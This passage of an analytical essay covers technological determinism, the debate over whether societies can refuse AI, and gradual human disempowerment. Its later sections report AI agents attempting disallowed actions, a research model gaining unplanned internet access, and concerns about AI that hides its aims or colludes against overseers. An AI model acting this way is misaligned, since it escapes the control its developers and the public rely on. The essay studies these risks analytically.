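- *Long-run trends* point the same way across many societies, towards faster transport, stronger materials and greater use of energy.

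Technological politics is hardly a loss of control, since somebody gets what they wanted. Dafoe also thinks scholars have exaggerated how often early choices fix the path of a technology. He doubts that more early investment would have greatly changed the outcome for electric cars or solar power, because costs and benefits usually matter more. This view conflicts with Arthur's model of lock-in. Dafoe is most interested in long-run trends, because people's intentions alone do not seem to explain them.

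### Why choice looks wider from close up

Dafoe argues that constructivists and determinists can both be right because they study different scales. Scholars who read company files and interview engineers usually find that people had choices, while those who compare whole societies over centuries usually find that the choices made little difference. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some show that wind or thrown stones make waves, while one notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. Nobody can yet explain this pattern, which is a real weakness, but the others would be wrong to dismiss it for that reason.

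The difference between the two groups of scholars could have another cause, since people who already believe in human choice may prefer archives to statistics. To make his case, Dafoe needs a mechanism that leaves people free in the short run but still produces a trend in the long run.

### Competition as the mechanism

Dafoe calls his mechanism *military–economic adaptationism*. Every way of life needs resources to sustain itself and more to spread. People may choose a technology because of their religion, taste or politics, but if one group uses a technology to become richer or stronger, its neighbours eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. He treats this mechanism and mild versions of constructivism as special cases of a broader theory in which several forces select among technologies. In his thesis he placed the environment above military and economic competition,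 because a society can defeat its neighbours and still ruin the land it depends on.

This effect can be strong. Suppose two societies each start with an output of 1. One adopts every useful technology and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other is more selective and grows by 1 per cent. After *t* years their outputs are 1.03^*t* and 1.01^*t*.

| Years | Faster society | Slower society | Slower society's share of the total |
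|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 50 | 4.38 | 1.64 | 27% |
| 100 | 19.22 | 2.70 | 12% |

After ten years the slower society has given up very little, and a historian who studied only that decade would conclude that it had a free choice. After a century it holds about 12 per cent of the total. By then the two societies' combined growth rate has risen from 2 per cent to about 2.75 per cent, although neither has changed its policy. Someone who saw only the combined figures would see progress speeding up but find no decision that explained it.

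The slower society has to respond because its rival can outspend it. Slow growth alone would not force it to, since it is still 2.7 times as rich as when it started. But if the faster society spends 5 per cent of its output on its armed forces, the slower one must spend about 36 per cent of its own to match it.

Wars are rare, so a close study of a particular decision will seldom find a war that forced it. Dafoe replies that people anticipate the danger. Engineers test wings in wind tunnels instead of crashing aeroplanes, and governments can likewise imagine a defeat and reform in time to avoid it. This is plausible but, as Dafoe acknowledges, it makes the theory harder to test, because a minister may buy the same weapons whether he fears a rival or wants national greatness.

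His main historical case is Japan, which abandoned its long isolation after American steamships arrived in 1853. He also cites Hughes on British electricity, saying that local systems lasted until the Second World War, when they became too expensive. In fact, the national grid dates from 1926, after competition had failed for two decades to force a change.

### When competition compels

The mechanism requires a real rivalry, in which one side's gain can deprive the other of something it needs. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not base its housing policy on fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks arguments about national security still influence governments. The pressure is also weaker when societies are far apart or well defended, or when trade lets a slower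 society benefit from a faster one's inventions.

The technology must also give the competing group a real advantage. A machine that strengthens managers against their own workers may do nothing for the firm against its rivals, as McCormick found with his costly moulding machines. If two designs are about equally good, competition doesn't determine which one people choose. Competition can therefore explain why factories in so many countries use computerised machine tools, but not why operators could edit the programs at Kongsberg and not at Lynn. Historians also have to measure the advantage independently of whether the technology spread. Otherwise the theory becomes as circular as the careless use of momentum.

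Finally, the rivals must be unable to make an agreement that they can check and enforce. Two societies that both dislike a weapon may each build it because neither can trust the other not to. If inspectors could reliably detect cheating, and the penalty outweighed the gain, both could forgo the weapon without falling behind.

### Different causes, different remedies

If ownership is the main cause, the remedy is to change who makes the decisions. Workers could have a right to information about new systems, as at Kongsberg, or governments could attach conditions to the research they fund. Noble thought that lasting alternative designs would come only after such a shift in power. He wrote the book for a confident labour movement, but recalled in a 2010 preface that the movement's promise had vanished by the time he finished.

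If competition is the main driver of technology, new owners will face the same rivals as the old ones. A worker-owned factory still has to sell at a price customers will pay. The remedy then has to bind all the competitors, through a law, a treaty or a common standard.

Some measures do both. Norway's national metalworkers' union made an agreement with the employers' federation that gave unions a say in decisions about new technology. This moved power within each firm without putting any federation member at a disadvantage to the others, although it could not bind foreign competitors.

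### Dafoe on artificial intelligence

Dafoe later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, and by the time of the 80,000 Hours interview he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Some critics argue that calling artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of what is possible, or they will waste their effort on changes the system resists. He thinks breakthroughs in AI come when computing becomes cheap enough. Researchers had the basic methods for training neural networks long before they could use them well, and once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment.

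One strategy for making AI safer is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, as if engineers had invented the seat belt before the car. Dafoe supports this but thinks it is difficult, because someone has to find two workable paths, predict where each leads and choose one that the market would not have taken anyway. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help train it. Researchers worried about AGI helped develop the method, but companies also needed it to make useful products. He suggests it might have arrived about two years later without those researchers. He therefore favours work that companies would not do in time, such as preparing for systems that hide their true aims.

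Dafoe puts even more weight on cooperation between governments. He argues that if states could coordinate, they could limit even an imperfectly controlled AI to safe uses. Without coordination, rival powers could end up in a disastrous conflict even if each had an AI that faithfully served its own side. He has promoted research on AI systems that are better at bargaining and at making promises others can trust. He accepts that such systems might also collude against the people overseeing them.

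His own career fits this theory less well. He joined DeepMind partly because he believes that a few people's ideas and character matter enormously at decisive moments. That belief is consistent with the theory if competition sometimes leaves leaders real room to choose, but he gives no general way to recognise such moments in advance. The view that competition drives the race is also convenient for anyone at a leading AI company. That doesn't make it false, but a company that holds it has good reason to support rules that would bind both itself and its rivals.

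## Whether societies can refuse or redirect a technology

Rules that bind every competitor can work only if societies can refuse a technology that some people want. A society may stop a technology for good, delay it, or accept it in a different form, and evidence about one of these outcomes is often poor evidence about the others. People who think the course of technology is fixed mostly argue that nobody can stop it. Their oldest evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things.

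### What simultaneous inventions show

Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list contains 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Four astronomers observed sunspots in 1611, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), says Bell beat Gray to the patent office by a few hours.

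The list is less strict than its fame suggests. Most of the entries are scientific discoveries, and only the last thirteen form a group of practical machines such as the sewing machine. Some of the pairs were far from simultaneous. Gregor Mendel published his results on heredity 35 years before three botanists rediscovered them, and another entry pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who wrote about eighteen centuries later.

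Robert Merton turned such lists into a general theory. Merton (1963) noted that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed out that discoveries are often duplicated, so the idea had itself been discovered several times. He held that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning one that several people make independently, and that a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose results stayed unknown after his death until other scientists found them independently. The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a similar argument about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He cites surveys of hundreds of important inventions, which found that two or more teams made almost all of them at about the same time. When only one team made an invention, it had often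 done so by accident.

Merton's theory is hard to test. Once people know of a discovery they have no reason to make it again, so a discovery made only once is not evidence against the theory. Lists of duplicates also can't show how common duplication is, because they weren't drawn from a complete record of inventions. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that also count discoveries made only once. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model they make in a shared database, and separate teams had worked on the same protein at the same time in only 2.9 per cent of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate, about 2.5 per cent of projects. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02 per cent of American patents.

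Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody else will publish the idea, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, which Clancy suggests for ideas that look important in advance, the figure falls to 12 per cent. Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly secure, but many of its branches depend on who happened to be working on them.

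*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a much larger study, supports Merton on breakthroughs. It analysed over 40 million articles to find papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. Breakthroughs tended to come as multiples, although two papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery.

The evidence from simultaneous inventions leaves out devices that no one built because no one would pay for them. Bell and Gray's work on the telephone also fits Hughes's explanation of simultaneous invention, since both had been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, a problem that mattered only because the United States already had a large telegraph industry. Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that a society will probably get a device if it wants the device and has the components, but they don't show that it had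 to want the device or that it must use it.

### Heilbroner's argument from sequence

Heilbroner also argued in his 1967 essay that technology advances along a single main path, on which no society can reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity. He offered two pieces of evidence besides simultaneous invention. The first was that technology makes no sudden leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. The second was that many scientists, he thought, could predict in general terms what would be possible in 25 or even 50 years.

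He explained the order by inventors' need for existing knowledge and for industries that can make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood their steam engine but struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder, because accurate metalworking on that scale was difficult. An advanced machine also requires many other trades to adapt their products to it, which takes capital that a society can build up only slowly.

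Heilbroner said this made his view plausible but did not prove it, and he gave social conditions a large role. For example, interchangeable parts failed in France and England, where neither the government nor the market supported them enough, but succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive and the government helped. He also thought determinism was mainly a problem of one period in history, when market forces were strong and public control of technology was still rudimentary, so he expected people might one day direct technology.

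Some inventions must come before others, which limits the order of invention without fixing it. If A must come before B, and C before D, six of the 24 possible orders of the four inventions remain. An essay in Asterisk, which describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, gives the hourglass as an example of how long people can leave a possibility unused. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and the Egyptians had water clocks long before that. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. The essay concludes that nobody can use the database to predict the next big technology.

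### The Mechanize essay

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, revived the argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that people discover the order in which technologies develop rather than choose it. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. Their examples include the method of smelting aluminium that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found independently in 1886. Another is the Aztecs, who had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, although their civilisation had developed apart from Spain's for over 10,000 years.

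Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that refusal fails when a technology quickly gives its users an overwhelming economic or military advantage and has no good substitute. Even then, they say, governments may delay the technology or regulate its use. This position is much weaker than their opening claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

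They think AI meets these conditions. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They therefore expect machines that replace workers to outcompete machines that help workers. They welcome this because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute. He named the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He objects that societies often have everything they need for a technology but do not use it. The Aztecs, for example, could have built handcarts but put wheels only on toys. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs instead of having the animals pull carts. Steep roads with flights of steps may explain part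 of this, but then local conditions determine which technology is efficient, so there is less reason to expect every society to follow the same path.

Drago's more serious objection is that nobody could prove the rule wrong. Its defenders can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they don't. As with Dafoe's mechanism, the solution is to judge the advantage separately from the outcome, which is at least roughly possible for some well-known cases. Drago also thinks the founders would not need to recruit engineers if automation were inevitable. This is less persuasive, because the founders openly say that people can make automation happen sooner.

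### Bombs, reactors and clones

Nuclear weapons are the essay's main example of a technology that people could not refuse. They are far more powerful than any conventional weapon, and several countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. But most countries never built them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s, and only nine have it now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. Barnett and colleagues could reply that many countries without a bomb rely on American protection as a kind of substitute. That would be consistent with their rule, but it also means that governments can make refusal possible by forming an alliance.

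Warnings about a technology can also speed its development. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs and German interest in uranium. *Technology and Society* treats the letter as a warning that set off a race to build what people feared. Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, so the Americans were racing a largely imaginary rival. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, see a similar danger in the debate about AI. People who are sure that AI will transform society have a reason to try to get it first, so calling AI inevitable can speed its development.

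Nuclear power fits the rule well. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. The decision had drawbacks, but the country could still get electricity from coal, gas and wind.

Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. They answer that a clone would take decades to grow up and give anyone an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed. This is reasonable, but delaying a technology for a generation is a considerable achievement. If governments could delay the most dangerous forms of AI for that long, researchers would have much more time to learn how to control them. Cloning also shows that a society can refuse some uses of a technology and allow others. Britain banned the cloning of babies in 2001 but let scientists apply for licences to clone embryos for research.

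### Airliners, guns and codes

Supersonic airliners were easy to refuse because ordinary jets were a good substitute for nearly everyone, which fits the rule. After Congress stopped paying for an American one, US regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which airlines flew from 1976 to 2003. It crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time but used far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet. The refusal may not be permanent, because President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in June 2025, and engineers are developing aircraft with a quieter boom.

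Japan stopped trying to improve guns for about two centuries but never gave them up altogether, although it is the most famous example of a country said to have given up a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and commanders were soon using them in large numbers. In the early seventeenth century the Tokugawa family defeated its rivals, restricted gun-making to licensed smiths and ordered few new guns. In 1979 the writer Noel Perrin presented this as proof that a country can give up such a weapon, but later historians have shown that farmers kept many guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops.

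The Tokugawa could do this because they had no strong enemy at home and no foreign power threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed. Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that guns offered little advantage to a ruler without rivals. But then the advantage depends on the rivalry as well as the weapon, and people can sometimes end a rivalry, either by conquest, as the Tokugawa did, or by agreement between governments.

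The case of encryption supports the rule better. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Businesses needed strong encryption to sell things online, and weak encryption could not take its place.

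Another explanation is that anyone could copy an encryption program for almost nothing, and officials could not see who had it. Making the fuel for a nuclear bomb, by contrast, requires large plants or reactors that inspectors can visit. Barnett and colleagues leave out this difference, which may matter as much as the size of the advantage. The failed policy also had a lasting effect on the technology. It required American companies to sell weakened versions of their software abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys.

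### Changing the course without stopping it

Drago considers renewable energy the best example of redirection. Wind and solar power once cost much more than coal. Governments subsidised them because of the damage fossil fuels do, and they can now compete on price. Drago says renewables make up close to half of electricity production, but that figure is nearer their share of generating capacity. They supply about a third of the world's electricity, even with hydropower included. Dafoe may be right that early investment changed little in the long run, but without subsidies cheap solar panels would probably have arrived years later. Such a delay matters a great deal for the climate, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

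Drago wants developers to do something similar with AI by building systems that help people do their jobs. He expects a large market for them, because people will pay to avoid being replaced. But employers usually choose the equipment. If a machine alone can do a job for less than a worker with an excellent tool, the worker's willingness to pay for the tool may not save the job. Renewable energy needed subsidies before it could compete, and AI that helps workers might need them too. Drago thinks people would have to act early, while they still have wages to spend and companies still want their business.

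Jan Kulveit, who has written about gradual disempowerment, objects that the Mechanize argument treats humanity's lack of coordination as permanent. People might become better at acting together, and could then choose deliberately between technologies. Another critic replied that such a change could take centuries, while the problems of AI will arrive within decades. But cooperation sometimes doesn't require a new kind of civilisation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. It helped that chemical companies could develop substitutes for the banned gases, and AI may not have substitutes.

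Others have argued that a few decisions matter far more than the rest. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of five American missiles was false, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. His example is good evidence against the view that individual choices make no difference to history. It is weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues, because nuclear weapons already existed and Petrov only helped to decide whether people would use them. Another critic accepts that full automation is coming but thinks societies can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits from them. Noble's comparison of Lynn and Kongsberg supports this, since workers using the same machine tools had much more control in one factory than in the other.

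### Pauses, chip controls and proposed limits in 2026

AI developers and governments have recently begun to test some of these possibilities. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. So a leading company can pause briefly and restart differently, even with strong competitors. But the pause is weak evidence about whether any company would stop for a year, because eleven days gave competitors little time to gain ground and OpenAI had its own reasons to want control of its models.

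Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that critics used this decision against the company. Dafoe's mechanism would lead us to expect the decision, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to companies that continue. But the decision does not prove that competition left Anthropic no choice, since a company may also drop an expensive promise because it wants to grow. An open-ended promise to stop could also cost far more than OpenAI's short pause.

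The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022 to slow a rival down, without giving up the technology itself. Such attempts have a mixed record. China kept the secret of silk production from the West for centuries, but Barnett and colleagues note that people smuggled machine designs out of Britain in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban. Chinese companies legally avoided the chip controls by using data centres in other countries. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power.

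It is too early to measure the effect of that rule. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best closed models on public release, so the earlier controls had not produced a long delay. The new ones may do more. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the model's developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. But the controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that DeepSeek already uses Huawei's chips to serve substantial numbers of requests.

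On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits that would apply to competing companies together, which addresses the weakness of one company's promise to stop alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) explains that companies would agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is only a proposal, and companies would need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

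Kaplan's objection matters because rivals have to be able to check that the other side is keeping an agreement. Inspectors might do better to count the chips in large data centres, which are much harder to hide than copies of a program. But as training methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with fewer chips, so governments would have to keep lowering any limit based on computing power.

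## What these theories anticipated about structural AI risk

A limit on new models would leave firms and governments free to hand more work to the models they already have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that handing over work in this way is a structural risk, because people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its users asked. Ellul, Mumford, Galbraith and Winner would have recognized much of this account, but they seldom asked why large institutions have served people as well as they have, which is the question the paper starts from.

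### Why institutions have needed people

Institutions may serve people's interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, or because institutions have never been able to work without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society whose institutions didn't need people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and the customer has money because somebody needs the customer's work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. If AI can do almost all mental work more cheaply, there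 may be few other tasks to move to. Money would then no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator has to keep the army loyal, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might not. The closest existing example of a state that depends less on its people is the *rentier state*, which relies largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens.

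Norway complicates this example. It earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. So a state that needs its citizens' taxes less does not automatically stop serving them. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, whereas AI might remove all these needs at once.

Culture has also depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on, so ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit. Their early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.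 But people chose to post those conversations because they found them interesting, so in this case AI helped people spread an idea and had not yet replaced them.

### How a loss in one area spreads to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments protect people who lose their jobs to AI, they can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. The companies would also have money to spend on changing the policy, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes in their favour.

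Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who have little influence in the states where they live. In *absolute disempowerment*, which could lead to human extinction, people cannot even meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses can make more profitable use of land and energy.

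The step from the first degree to the second is the least certain part of the argument. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 60 per cent to 2 per cent, people would still have more than three times as much as before. This calculation assumes that land and food do not become scarce and that whoever holds power still respects people's property. Kulveit and colleagues doubt the second assumption. They cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost influence without going hungry, so their history is better evidence for relative disempowerment.

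### Decisions that people still make

Ellul, Galbraith and Winner all described people who keep making decisions without directing the result. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians still pass laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. These politicians are in nearly the same position as Galbraith's company president, who could not sensibly overrule his specialists.

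People can take advice without losing control, however. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deference as harmful only if it gives people a false picture of reality, or leads them to judgements and actions that are not authentically their own. A minister who adopts an AI system's tax proposal is still in control if she understands what the proposal will do and wants that result. This test is useful, but it raises the same difficulty as Marcuse's false needs, because somebody has to decide which judgements are authentic.

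The study also explains how individual losses could become structural. Suppose teams of people and AI systems produce work that reflects different values from those of people working alone. If the mixed teams are more efficient, they could still win most of the business, and important work would drift away from human values.

### Markets, regulators and needs

Winner listed ways large systems control their markets, their regulators and the wants they are supposed to serve. Kulveit and colleagues see the same behaviour among AI companies, which have a financial reason to oppose some kinds of regulation. They add that some people in close relationships with AI companions are trying to make such relationships more acceptable. In Winner's examples managers usually did the persuading, but here users do it. Reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the available means, may therefore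 happen without a sales campaign.

The theories differ more about where this leads. Galbraith and Winner worried that firms shaped people's wants, but firms did so only because those wants mattered to them. Ford, for example, advertised the Mustang because it had to sell the car to somebody. In the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, almost all economic activity serves AI operations, and firms would gain little by persuading people of anything. People would then be in a weaker position than Galbraith's manipulated consumer.

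Winner also expected power to remain divided among many large systems, each protecting itself. Ellul thought techniques depended on one another too closely for people to reform them separately. Kulveit and colleagues are closer to Ellul's view, but they explain the interdependence through ordinary channels such as taxes, lobbying and advertising, which researchers can study one at a time.

### Dependence that people cannot undo

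Kulveit and colleagues expect that once much of cultural life passes through AI systems, people will keep using them because they would lose too much by leaving, much like what Loeb called blackmail. Refusing to use these systems might become like going to court without a lawyer.

They also describe *anticipatory disinvestment*. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will learn languages, and agencies will stop training beginners. A few years later, fewer people will be able to translate without AI, even if the systems turn out worse than expected. Expectations worked similarly for the laser gyroscope that MacKenzie studied.

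In Hughes's account of momentum, people and technical systems depend on each other. Chicago could not easily give up its power system, but the system could not have run for a day without its staff and would have had no income without its customers. Each side could hurt the other by withdrawing. AI could create a new, one-sided dependence, in which people would suffer if they withdrew but the system would carry on.

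### Competition and the cost of a human check

The older theories match the new one most closely on competition. Ellul argued that a government facing hostile propaganda has to use propaganda itself or lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that give it up, and states to face the same pressure from other states. They quote a claim much like Ellul's from a 2024 article on competition between states, that "what is effective becomes mandatory" whether or not it is good for people.

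The pressure to drop human checks might grow as AI systems become cheaper. Suppose an insurance company has an AI system assess each claim and pays a clerk $5 to check the result. If the system costs $5 per claim, the company spends $10, and a rival that drops the check can halve its costs. If the system's cost then falls to 10 cents, the company spends $5.10, and the rival can cut its costs by 98 per cent. The clerk's speed and pay have not changed, but the check now accounts for nearly all the cost. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to government, arguing that institutions which see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will "rationally optimize it away".

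In the same example, the clerk could still keep the job. If the checks prevent mistakes that would cost more than $5 per claim on average, a company that drops them loses money. And if the law requires every insurer to make the checks, none gains an advantage by skipping them. Competition removes human judgement only where that judgement costs a firm more than it saves and no rule requires all firms to keep it.

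### AI that does AI research

Ellul's claim that technique augments itself used to sound like a figure of speech, since people did all the inventing, but it has become more literal. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) estimates that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, but on either figure the change took about half a year. Claude also worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research, though it was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

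OpenAI's November report measured how often the company's agents finish a research task without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

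These figures cover who does the work, not how much faster it goes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the change in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, which on a simple reading means that the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

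That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. A few months of rapid growth are a weak basis for such a forecast, though METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

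AI development now shows a pattern Ellul described in the history of textiles, where a faster machine at one stage left the next stage too slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code became the bottleneck as a result. Hughes would have called review a reverse salient. The obvious fix is to let AI do more of the reviewing.

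Something like this has already happened with the supervision of agents. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company screened each action before it took effect. There were more than a billion screening decisions that month, or over 370 a second, so software must have made most of them.

A shortage of scientists and technicians would eventually have limited the geometric growth that Ellul described. AI also removes that limit, because a company can run more agents as long as it can get the chips, electricity and money. These have limits too, but they can grow much faster than the number of trained researchers.

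Ellul's theory also fits less well because it holds that nobody plans the advance of technique. But OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It adds that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Kaplan of Anthropic writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. So the people in charge can foresee this process, and some of them have set a date for it, but they may not be able to control how fast their competitors go.

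### What the older theories missed

Most of the older theorists assumed that large systems would keep needing people. In Mumford's account, the megamachine broke up when its human parts stopped obeying. Ellul called human beings "always necessary", and Butler compared machines' need for people to clover's need for bees.

Their remedies relied on the same assumption. Mumford wanted people to withdraw their cooperation, and the Berkeley speech that inspired Winner called for much the same. Refusal works only if the system needs the people who refuse. If a company has no employees, nobody can go on strike against it. Mumford came closest to seeing this. He noticed that the builders of the modern megamachine were replacing disobedient people with automatic equipment, but he still thought people could simply walk out.

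Kulveit and colleagues therefore add something important by treating the need for people as a safeguard. Their argument also implies that this safeguard weakens gradually. While firms and governments still need most people, those people can bargain.

The older theorists also did not foresee artifacts that pursue goals. Heidegger described the airliner on its runway as "completely unautonomous", and Winner conceded that machines do not want anything. Butler is a partial exception, since his scholar warned that machines might become conscious. An AI agent can plan how to carry out a task, and it sometimes attempts actions its developers do not allow. Reuters reports that Anthropic blocked more than 21,000 of its agents' actions in August, about one in 47,000, though many may have been harmless.

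This omission matters more for theories of a sudden AI takeover than for gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system has to seek power. But goals still make a difference. An official who has to enforce a cruel rule may quietly make an exception, whereas an AI system instructed to apply it may do so every time. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to follow bad incentives more effectively than people do, so the same incentives could do more harm.

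The older theorists gave hardly any dates, probabilities or measures. Ellul described a "probable" course without estimating how probable it was. Winner suggested one measure but didn't try it, and Demsetz had to devise his own tests of Galbraith's claims.

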